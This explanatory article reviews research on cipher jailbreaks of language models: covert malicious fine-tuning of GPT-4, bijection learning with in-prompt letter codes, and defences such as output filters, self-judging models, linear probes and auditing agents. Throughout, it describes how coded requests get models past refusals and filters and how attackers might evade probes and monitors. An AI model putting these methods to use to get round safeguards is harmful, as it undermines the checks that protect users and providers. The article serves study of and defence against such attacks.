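| Complete attack, English | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Complete attack, cipher, answers decoded | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

A provider that tested the fine-tuned model only in English would have found it slightly safer than the original, which had answered about three of the 520 requests. Asking more questions in English would not have revealed that the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 517 of the requests when they were in the cipher.

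The two middle rows are evidence about why codes work. GPT-4's original safety training almost certainly included nothing in this cipher, yet after learning it from harmless text, the model still refused nearly three quarters of the coded requests. Its safety training therefore carried over considerably to a new code, which the simplest version of mismatched generalisation would not predict. The transfer was incomplete, since the model gave harmful answers to 25.8% of requests in the cipher but only 1.7% in English. Training on harmful coded text removed most of the remaining refusals.

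### Filtering the conversation

The attacker still has to use the model, and the provider can filter its inputs and outputs. To imitate an output filter, Halawi and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-4, which had not learned the cipher, judge the coded answers. It labelled 4.2% of them harmful, compared with 99.4% when the same answers were decoded first.

GPT-4 labelled 91.1% of the coded answers unclear and only 4.6% refusals, so the low figure does not mean that it classed them as harmless. A filter that blocked everything unclear would have stopped nearly all of the conversation, but it would also have produced more false positives. The experiment shows that a filter for recognisable harm misses the cipher, but not that the traffic would look normal to a suspicious provider.

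The verse code is less open to that suspicion because its output is readable English. GPT-4 judged 9% of the answers harmful before decoding and 95.1% after. Halawi and colleagues attribute the increase from 4.2% to 9% to telltale words, such as drug names, that remain visible at the ends of lines. Some later accounts confuse the two codes. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* reports the 99.4% figure for the substitution cipher, but *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) attributes it to the verse code.

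Familiar codes, by contrast, did not hide harmful answers from GPT-4. Halawi and colleagues re-encoded their model's decoded answers in Base64 and in the Caesar cipher CipherChat had used, which has a shift of three. GPT-4 labelled 99.2% of the Base64 answers and 99.4% of the Caesar answers harmful, nearly the same rate as in plain English. A model that can converse in a code without special training can usually also filter text in that code, so a filter built on GPT-4 would catch harmful answers in CipherChat's codes even though those codes could get past GPT-4's refusals.

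The familiar codes were also less effective at getting past refusals. On AdvBench, the original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests in Base64 and 34.0% of those in the Caesar cipher. The Caesar figure is less than half the rate CipherChat reported for requests about crime, though the two studies used different requests and judges.

### What the attacker loses

Halawi and colleagues used the 1,172 multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge to measure how much the attack reduced the model's ability. The original GPT-4 answered 96.4% correctly in English. After learning the cipher, it answered 80.5% correctly in code, and after the complete attack, 75.3%. Most of the loss came from working in the cipher. The harmful training lowered the score by about five more points, perhaps because it narrowed what the model was good at.

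For comparison, Llama 2 70B, then one of the best models with downloadable weights, scored 57.4% in English. An attacker could have removed that model's safety training without any provider watching. The covert attack was worth the effort only because GPT-4 using coded text was clearly better than a downloadable model using plain English, and that advantage would disappear if downloadable models caught up.

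The verse code preserved more ability, with a score of 84.3%. Halawi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 reasons better in the language it was trained on. However, a 200-word answer needs 200 lines of verse. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of the quality of long answers in either code.

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the cipher. It scored 85.2% on the questions in English but 26.0% in cipher, close to chance, even though it had the same cipher training as GPT-4. As with CipherChat, the weaker model was safer because it could not use the code. Halawi and colleagues expect such attacks to become more powerful as models grow. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also reports that the gap between a model's reasoning in English and in cipher shrinks as models get larger.

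### Asking the fine-tuned model to check itself

Even if the ordinary GPT-4 cannot read the cipher, the provider can use the fine-tuned model to check coded answers. Halawi and colleagues had the fine-tuned GPT-4 judge its own coded answers, and it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful. This applies the principle of safety-capability parity from *Jailbroken*, because the checking model can read the code as well as the model it checks.

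Nearly all of those answers were harmful, so a judge that labeled every answer harmful would have done just as well. The researchers therefore also had the fine-tuned model judge coded answers from the version with only harmless training. Its verdicts matched ordinary GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded text 95% of the time. The version with only harmless training refused most requests, so if the sample included refusals, this agreement is better evidence that the judge can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The researchers don't report a false positive rate for harmless coded conversations.

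The results suggest that the attack changed what GPT-4 would write without destroying its ability to recognise harm. A provider can't rely on this, however, because the attacker chooses the training data. This model wasn't trained to defeat safety checks, but a real attacker could add training that makes it call everything harmless or refuse to judge. The provider might then trust a monitor that the attacker controls. The 99.2% is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of how the check would perform against a determined attacker.

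Halawi and colleagues also proposed training a probe to detect harmful content, reasoning that a model must represent a subject internally to write about it, whatever code it uses. They could not try this on GPT-4 because OpenAI does not release its weights. In 2025, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested such probes on an open model, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs.

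### Disclosure and access

The researchers carried out the attack as members of OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders test the company's systems by attacking them. They worked with OpenAI throughout and gave it more than 90 days' notice before publishing. At the time, only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the experiment. Halawi and colleagues suggested keeping such limits on any model far more capable than its open counterparts, and monitoring the partners who do have access.

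The restriction did not last for OpenAI's newer models. Fine-tuning of GPT-4o became generally available on 20 August 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Halawi and colleagues had designed the covert attack to pass both of these checks, among others, but they had not tried it on GPT-4o.

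OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* list, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start training jobs since 7 May 2026, and existing customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. The notice does not link the closure to coded attacks. OpenAI also set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues attacked.

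## October 2024: arbitrary codes taught inside the prompt

Covert malicious fine-tuning depends on a training service that the provider can restrict or close. In October 2024, Brian Huang, Maximilian Li and Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, showed in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that an attacker can instead teach a model a new code in the prompt. This method, which they call bijection learning, gives the provider no training data to inspect.

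An ordinary program first generates a random letter table. The prompt gives the table and example passages in both English and code. The harmful request and the model's answer are both in this code, and the program decodes the answer into English. Models make small spelling mistakes when they write in a newly learned code, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini correct the decoded answers. They checked that its corrections agreed with human judgement and added no content.

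Random tables had failed when Yuan and colleagues tried them in 2023, but the newer models were probably better at in-context learning, and the examples were now whole passages of text. The most successful tables also changed only some of the letters.

### Random tables

An attacker can adjust how hard the code is by changing its dispersion, the number of letters that the table changes, from 0 (plaintext) to 26 (the whole alphabet). Suppose a table turns a into e, e into t and t into a, and leaves the other 23 letters alone. Its dispersion is 3, and it turns "the cat sat" into "aht cea sea".

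Encoding length is the number of characters that stand for each changed letter. If a becomes 41, e becomes 26 and t becomes 93, the encoding length is 2, and the same three words become "93h26 c4193 s4193". Huang, Li and Tang mostly used letters and numbers, but codes that replaced letters with whole tokens from a model's vocabulary worked too.

Dispersion lets the attacker make a code slightly easier for a weak model or slightly harder for a strong one. With earlier codes, a model usually either had learned the code or hadn't, and the attacker could do little to change that.

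About 23 billion letter tables have a dispersion of exactly 8, since there are C(26,8) = 1,562,275 ways to choose which eight letters to change and 14,833 ways to rearrange them so that none stays in its place. If 16 letters change and the symbols are the numbers from 10 to 99, there are more than 10^37 tables. Many of these tables are almost duplicates, since two that differ only in j, q, x and z encode most sentences identically, but a developer still could not list them all and train against each one. It would have to train on a random sample and hope that the model's refusals carried over to the rest, as they partly did when Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher using only harmless text.

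Besides letter tables, new codes can come from chaining reversible text transformations, as in Huang's (2024) follow-up, *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*. For example, reversing "hello" and then shifting each letter forward three places gives "roohk". An attack that sampled such chains at random also achieved competitive success rates on several leading models.

### Trying again with a new table

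With a large supply of codes, an attacker can try the same request in many different forms. This matters most when a company fixes the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, at 0. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating a Base64 request gains almost nothing. Encoding the request with a new table changes the prompt and can produce a different answer. Huang, Li and Tang ran their attacks at temperature 0.

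Researchers can easily mistake copies of one attempt for many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that rely on repeated attempts, reports that this happened in part of its experiments. Every stored answer was genuine, but they all came from repeating the same attempt. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 6, this is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%.

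This formula applies to a single request, and it overstates success if p is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If a model answers half of the requests 40% of the time and always refuses the other half, the average is still 20% per attempt. But six attempts succeed on about 48% of requests, instead of the 74% calculated with the formula, and no number of attempts can raise the success rate above 50%.

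*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same effect for repeated attempts in general, including jailbreaks. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across a collection of requests falls much more slowly if many of them have a tiny chance of success on each attempt, because those requests need a very large number of attempts to succeed.

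### Results on HarmBench

Huang, Li and Tang tested five models on the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set. They kept adding attempts until the success rate levelled off, so the number of attempts differs between models. In the table, "one attempt" is the average success rate of a single random code, and "all attempts" counts a request as successful if any of the codes obtained a harmful answer. The last column applies the same rule to eleven earlier encodings, including Base64, ROT13, Morse, the Caesar cipher and SelfCipher.

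| Model | Symbols and dispersion | Attempts | One attempt | All attempts | Eleven earlier encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two-digit numbers, 16 | 20 | 46.7% | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Letters, 12 | 20 | 30.8% | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Two-digit numbers, 16 | 20 | 23.7% | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Letters, 8 | 36 | 13.9% | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | Letters, 8 | 40 | 9.7% | 59.1% | 28.1% |

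The attack worked on the two OpenAI models with codes that changed only 8 of the 26 letters. Success was highest for requests about illegal activity, cybercrime, and chemical and biological hazards.

Repeated attempts account for much of the success, especially on GPT-4o, where the success rate rose sixfold between the first attempt and the fortieth. With p = 9.7% and n = 40, the simple formula predicts 98% for GPT-4o, but about two fifths of the requests failed in all 40 codes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it predicts almost 100%, but the measured rate was 86.3%.

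The researchers also tested 50 requests from AdvBench. Bijection learning succeeded on 94% of them against both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with six and nine attempts respectively, while the eleven earlier encodings succeeded on none. Against GPT-4o, bijection learning succeeded on 66% and the earlier encodings on 18%. By late 2024, some models refused nearly all well-known requests written in well-known codes but still answered the same requests in a code they had just learned.

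### Comparing attacks with unequal numbers of attempts

The comparison with earlier encodings is biased toward bijection learning, which had 20 to 40 attempts per request, while the earlier encodings had eleven in total. With a single attempt, bijection learning did worse than those eleven combined on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that comparison is biased against it.

The published figures and a formula from *Depth, Not Breadth* give a minimum success rate for eleven attempts. If k of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, a random selection of N of them contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N). This equals N/M when only one attempt succeeded and is higher when more did. On the Claude models, a random eleven of the 20 attempts would therefore include a success for, on average, at least 11/20 of the requests that had one among all 20.

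This gives at least 47% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% on Claude 3 Haiku and 43% on Claude 3 Opus, all above the results for the earlier encodings. The minimum for GPT-4o mini is 20%, above the 15.3% for the earlier encodings. Unequal numbers of attempts therefore cannot explain the whole advantage on these four models. The minimum for GPT-4o is 16%, below the 28.1% for the earlier encodings, so the calculation doesn't show which would have done better on that model.

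Huang, Li and Tang also tested attacks that use ordinary language. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. PAIR had as many attempts as bijection learning and succeeded on 9.7% to 25% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model. TAP had 58 attempts, more than bijection learning ever used, and succeeded on 10.3% to 34.4%, with the highest rate on GPT-4o. An earlier study had reported 94% for TAP on an early release of GPT-4o, but Huang, Li and Tang used the August 2024 release, which had stronger safety training.

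Giving attacks unequal numbers of attempts can distort any comparison of jailbreaks, coded or not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a study in which one attack could succeed with any of 392 answers while its rival had only one answer. With 392 attempts, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking that reversed when the researchers changed the rules. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that wraps them in fiction by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers per request, the attack using fiction won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain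 the whole reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing a jailbreak with the original request repeated the same number of times. Huang, Li and Tang did not include this baseline. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature, their stricter automatic judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Repetition would have added little at temperature 0, but an attacker who can choose the temperature could repeat the plain request with less effort.

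### The human check

GPT-4o mini first used HarmBench's instructions to judge whether each decoded answer was harmful. People then reviewed the answers it had flagged and kept only those that were practical, relevant to the request, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, an attempt was enough.

The check made much more difference to the OpenAI models than to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

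| Model | Automatic judge only | After human check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.1% |

Without it, GPT-4o mini would have appeared only seven points less vulnerable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of 22. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such distortions arise. Let α be an attack's true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR the share of other answers it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Two equally safe models will get different scores if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

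Repeated attempts make this problem worse because each answer gives the judge another chance to be wrong. A judge that mistakenly flags 2% of harmless answers has a 33% chance of flagging at least one out of 20, if its mistakes are independent. The human readers could remove such errors, but they did not look for harmful answers the judge had missed, so their check could only lower the success rate.

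### Between refusal and nonsense

Huang, Li and Tang varied the dispersion to see how the difficulty of the code affects success. They used a smaller set of 35 HarmBench requests, with six attempts at each, and tested Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini because these models were cheap enough for many repetitions.

The attack works best at intermediate dispersion, where the models refuse less but can still use the code. At low dispersion, the request is close to plaintext and the models often refuse it with a stock phrase. As dispersion rises, refusals fall towards zero and harmful answers become more common. Beyond a certain point, the models can no longer use the code. They repeat a phrase dozens of times, produce jumbled letters, or echo the request and ask how they can help. Success then falls, reaching zero on the smaller models at the highest dispersion.

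Replacing letters with numbers makes a code harder to learn. Number codes slightly reduced the attack's success on the two smaller models, because those models struggled to write coherent answers. But the most successful codes on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used two-digit numbers.

The code also made the models less capable on harmless tasks. The researchers tested this with coded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and included ten correctly answered examples in the prompt. They replaced the answer labels A to D with symbols so that the models could not confuse a coded letter with a label. Each model's score fell steadily as dispersion and encoding length increased. An attacker who uses a harder code to avoid refusals therefore gets less competent answers, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that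 jailbreaks generally reduce performance less as models improve.

Huang, Li and Tang attribute the rise in success to computational overload, meaning that working in the code leaves a model too little capacity to recognise harm. The curve is compatible with this, but mismatched generalisation would explain it equally well, as with the layered codes of Handa and colleagues.

### The claim that stronger models are more vulnerable

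The researchers plotted each model's MMLU score in a given code against the attack's success rate in that code. For the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the success rate rose and then fell as the code became easier and the MMLU score recovered. Within a family, they reported, more capable models had higher peak success rates and higher MMLU scores at those peaks, so their harmful answers would be more frequent and more competent. They concluded that greater ability creates new vulnerabilities and warned that bijection learning might become more effective on future models.

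The main HarmBench results only partly support this claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable Claude model, as predicted, but Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini, even with four more attempts, and on AdvBench the gap was 22 points. The plots are also based on only 35 requests, each worth almost three percentage points, so small differences between the peaks could be due to chance. Models in the same family can differ in safety training as well as ability, so the effect of ability is hard to isolate.

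The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a stronger model can keep more of its ability while working in a code. This makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker, but how often attacks succeed also depends on how well the developer's safety training covers unfamiliar codes. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, likewise found in tests on text classifiers that size alone gave little protection against attacks, while training against attacks helped more clearly.

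Google's Gemini models were an exception to the curve. The attack kept improving as the code became easier, and refusals never began to reduce its success. On these models, the code seems to have hindered the attack more than it hid the request. The rest of the prompt may have been enough to get past their safety training, much as SelfCipher got past GPT-4's in 2023 without encoding anything.

### Filters around the model

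*Jailbroken* had argued that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect. Huang, Li and Tang tested this by placing filters before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each filter was a general-purpose language model that received the full conversation up to that point and was instructed to look for unsafe content. The researchers made six attempts at each HarmBench request, using two-digit numbers and a dispersion of 16. They also sent 100 clearly harmless requests once each, using the same codes.

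| Filter model | Effect on attack success | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% success | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

The researchers had expected the Sonnet filter to do better because it was the same model as the one it guarded. It blocked no harmless requests, but it tripled the cost of running the system and still missed most of the attacks, so equal capability was evidently not enough. By contrast, the fine-tuned GPT-4 of Halawi and colleagues could recognise its own harmful answers in cipher. It had learned its cipher through extensive training, whereas the Sonnet filter had to pick up the code from the conversation it was judging.

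The counting method may also make the Sonnet filter look weaker than it was. If an attack on some request succeeds half the time, at least one of six attempts will succeed 98% of the time. A filter that stopped half of the harmful answers would reduce this only to 82%. A provider can partly compensate by acting on blocked messages, for example by suspending an account after several of them, so that the attacker cannot keep trying.

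Huang, Li and Tang dismiss the Haiku filter's success as overrefusal because it also blocked harmless requests. But those requests were in code too, and few customers converse in a random letter code. A provider might accept blocking nearly all such conversations if the filter let ordinary ones through. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter would do so, because it didn't test harmless requests in plain text or the encoded strings that programmers routinely paste.

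Another possible defence is to decode the message before judging it. In bijection learning the attacker has to give the model the table, so a provider that sees the whole prompt has it too. An ordinary program could use the table to decode the message and pass the plaintext to the filter. But the program would first have to find the table, and an attacker could present it in a form the program doesn't expect.

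### Cost and scope

An attack prompt with ten teaching examples takes roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, so 40 attempts at one request on GPT-4o would use one to two million. The prompt length also limits the attack to models that accept very long prompts. Huang, Li and Tang left open whether shorter prompts could work, perhaps on an open model already fine-tuned to use such codes.

An attacker could save some of this effort by reusing one table that works well. The researchers selected such a table for each of four models and tested it with one attempt per request. The success rates were 50.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.8% on Claude 3 Opus, 39.1% on Claude 3 Haiku and 26.3% on GPT-4o mini. Each table did better than the average random one, though this may be partly luck, since the researchers chose tables that appeared to perform well. A fixed table is easier for a provider to recognise and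 block than one that changes with every attempt.

The researchers informed the developers before publishing. All their tests were in English and mostly on a few commercial models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. They based their forecast partly on codes that were still too hard for models in 2024. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost all its ability when a table replaced every letter with a four- or five-digit number, but they expected later models to learn such codes and become vulnerable to them. Those models would be vulnerable only if safety training did not improve as quickly as their ability to read codes. Researchers could check this directly by trying letter codes on the models of 2026.

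## 2025 to 2026: detecting coded data in fine-tuning services

Unlike bijection learning, an attack through fine-tuning puts no letter table in the prompt, so the provider sees only the coded conversation. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, August 2025) tested the kind of probe that Halawi and colleagues had proposed for models fine-tuned this way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) tested an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuning job before the customer receives the model.

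### The CIFR benchmark

Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness) to measure whether a defence catches coded attacks and whether it leaves honest customers alone. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a range of datasets. The harmless datasets covered general questions and answers, specialist questions about proteins, and conversations with GPT-4 for the model to imitate.

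The harmful copies reproduced the covert attack of 2024 in seven codes. Three used random letter tables. Two hid the message in verse, one in the last word of each line, as in the original attack, and the other in the first. Another wrote letters as ASCII numbers. The seventh was a Polybius square, which replaces each letter with its row and column in a five-by-five grid. If the grid is in alphabetical order and I and J share a cell, "hello" becomes 23 15 31 31 34. CIFR's version rearranges the grid according to a keyword.

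The researchers also tried two stronger ciphers, including a simplified version of RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic. They dropped both because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoned too poorly for the attack to be useful, even in a letter-substitution cipher. An attacker is therefore limited to ciphers the model can learn, although Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn harder ones.

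To test whether a detector works on unfamiliar codes, the researchers kept three of the seven codes out of its training data. Two of these, a letter table and the last-word verse code, came from families the detector had seen. Only the Polybius square came from an unseen family, and it still replaces each letter with a fixed symbol, as the letter tables and ASCII do. CIFR therefore provides little evidence about detecting codes that work on a quite different principle.

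### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, with 8,192 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 70B. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5. The probe has weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.65 that the request is harmful.

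Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The language model does not change. Youstra and colleagues used the activations for the last token of the request, from layer 32 of the model's 80. Other layers near the middle worked about as well. They trained a single probe on all the fine-tuned copies in the training set, including copies they had deliberately attacked. A provider using this defence would have to do the same.

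The provider then chooses thresholds. It might block every request scoring above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person for review. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

### Four monitors compared

Youstra and colleagues compared the probe with three other monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation service, a small model that scores text for several categories of harm. The second was an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, instructed to watch for coded messages and mark anything doubtful as unsafe. For the third, they asked each fine-tuned Llama to judge its own input, much as Halawi and colleagues had asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 to judge its own answers.

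The table shows the share of harmful coded requests that each monitor flagged.

| Code | In the probe's training data | Moderation service | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned model itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Two letter tables | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
| Verse, first word | Yes | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Third letter table | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
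| Verse, last word | No | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Polybius square | No, new family | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The moderation service missed almost everything. It also performed poorly on plain English. On the harmless fine-tunes, the researchers mixed ordinary requests with harmful ones in plain English, and the service classified only 66% to 79% of them correctly on six of the seven test sets.

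Claude flagged every request in letters or numbers but fewer than half of those in one of the verse codes. It probably did not decode the letter tables. Claude was instructed to flag suspicious text, and scrambled letters look suspicious, while a few lines of verse look ordinary. The fine-tuned models had less trouble with verse because they had learned the code. As in 2024, though, nobody had trained them to mislead the provider.

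The probe did best overall, averaging 99.4% over the seven codes and 98.5% over the three unseen ones. It was slightly worse than Claude on the unseen letter table but much better on verse. On the harmless fine-tunes, it classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly, including questions about proteins.

CIFR contains no harmless encoded requests, which is a serious gap. The researchers did not define honest use of a coded model, so a monitor that flagged every encoded message would get a perfect score on all seven. This may be acceptable to a provider, since few customers need a private cipher. But it makes the scores hard to interpret, because the probe may have detected the encoding rather than the harm.

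### What the probe responds to

A probe trained only on plain English did poorly on codes it had not seen. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly, and further families brought smaller gains.

One explanation is that activations reflect both what a text means and how it is written. A probe trained only on English can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by features tied to English wording, and those features may be absent when the same request is encoded. Once the training data include harmful requests in both forms, those features no longer fit all the examples, so training shifts the probe's weights towards features that English and the code share. These have a good chance of appearing in other codes too. Youstra and colleagues therefore conclude that the model represents harm in a way that does not depend on the code.

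The probe may have learned only that coded text is harmful. Every coded request in its training set was harmful, so this was the easiest rule to learn. That rule would also produce a big jump after one family and carry over to new codes.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. In a further experiment, the researchers removed that direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. Roughly the first 100 probes still separated the examples almost perfectly, and probes up to about the 300th did better than chance. The researchers take this to mean that information about harm is spread over many directions, and they warn that any one probe may miss some of it. But coded and plain text differ in so many respects that probes detecting only code would also work along many directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probes detect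 harm or code.

Sel, He and colleagues provided better evidence in *Trojan-Speak* (2026). They found that an attacker with fine-tuning access can get past text filters while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%, and that probes detect the coded content much better than those filters do. They trained their probes only on plain text, then tested them on coded questions about biology. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was between 0.27 and 0.46 on models that had not learned the code, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on models that had. The coded text was the same in both cases, so these probes must have responded to what the model had understood, not to how the text looked.

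This seems to conflict with the English-only probe's poor performance in CIFR. Sel and colleagues used activations from every layer rather than one, which may have helped. The two measures also differ. A probe can rank harmful coded requests above harmless ones but give both low probabilities, so a threshold chosen for English would miss the harmful ones. In that case, the CIFR probe may have needed coded examples mainly to correct its threshold.

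### Attackers who adapt

Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against an attacker who knew about it. All their coded models came from the 2024 attack, whose designers had no probe to evade. An attacker who expected a probe could try to train the model so that its activations look harmless, and the 99% score does not predict how well the probe would detect such an attack.

Sel and colleagues tried to evade their own probes, but none of the training strategies they tested noticeably reduced detection. However, they cite 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers cut the detection rate of such monitors from 100% to zero by manipulating a model's activations. This kind of evasion is harder for a fine-tuning customer, who can't see the provider's probe, but nobody has yet reported a sustained attempt to evade a probe on a commercial service.

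Any monitor that examines one message at a time is also limited in what it can detect. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can convey dangerous knowledge through training examples and answers that are each harmless. They recommend defences that examine many samples together. Youstra and colleagues left open whether their probe would detect such attacks.

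### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini audit the whole fine-tuning job with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that chooses what to inspect next. It can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It can also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, rewrite those requests to match an attack it suspects, and write and run programs. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers.

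They tested the auditor on eight attacks. Two were the letter table and the last-word verse code of 2024. The other six included a hidden trigger phrase, a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, and number sequences written by a badly behaved model. Training on such sequences can pass the bad behaviour on to another model. They also tested the auditor on five harmless fine-tuning jobs, which included training on general instructions, protein data and texts in Kashmiri.

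All 13 models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the eight attacks had got past its existing checks. The two coded attacks ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The covert attack on GPT-4 had required special access in 2024, but a year later it worked on a newer model through an ordinary commercial service.

The auditor could learn a code from the training data. In one audit reproduced by Egler and colleagues, it read three examples, worked out the letter table and used it to encode a harmful question. The original GPT-4.1 replied that the message seemed to be scrambled. The fine-tuned model answered in code, and the auditor decoded the answer. The auditor also decoded the verse code, though with more difficulty, using a short program to pick out the hidden words. In 2024, GPT-4 had been unable to decode either code from 25 examples. This is a problem for the attacker, because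 any sufficiently capable reader can learn a code from the data used to teach it to the model.

The researchers ran 20 audits of each job, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. The table shows how many attack audits the auditor got right with different tools, depending on how many false positives the provider accepts.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
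|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus requests adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summary and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Standard requests reveal little because many of these models misbehave only in response to particular prompts. Detection improved most when the auditor could adapt its requests to what it had read in the data. The best detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, is for all eight attacks together, not for coded data alone. The auditor caught every attack at least some of the time and did worst on the number sequences.

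The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on allowing one false positive in 100 harmless audits, a rate of 1%. Allowing that one error raised the number of detected attacks from 10 to 90 out of 160. With one error in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true false positive rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five datasets, and a real service's customers have thousands of different ones.

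Two other results seem more reliable. The auditor caught 45.3% of attacks with no false positives when it had adapted requests but no summary or programs. In another version, ten auditors worked separately, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. That team could only read the training data and question both models, and it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%.

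Some of the alarms over harmless fine-tuning jobs were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can cause such slight damage, and an auditor with more tools is better at finding it. A skilled enough auditor could probably jailbreak a model that had no malicious training and then report it as dangerous.

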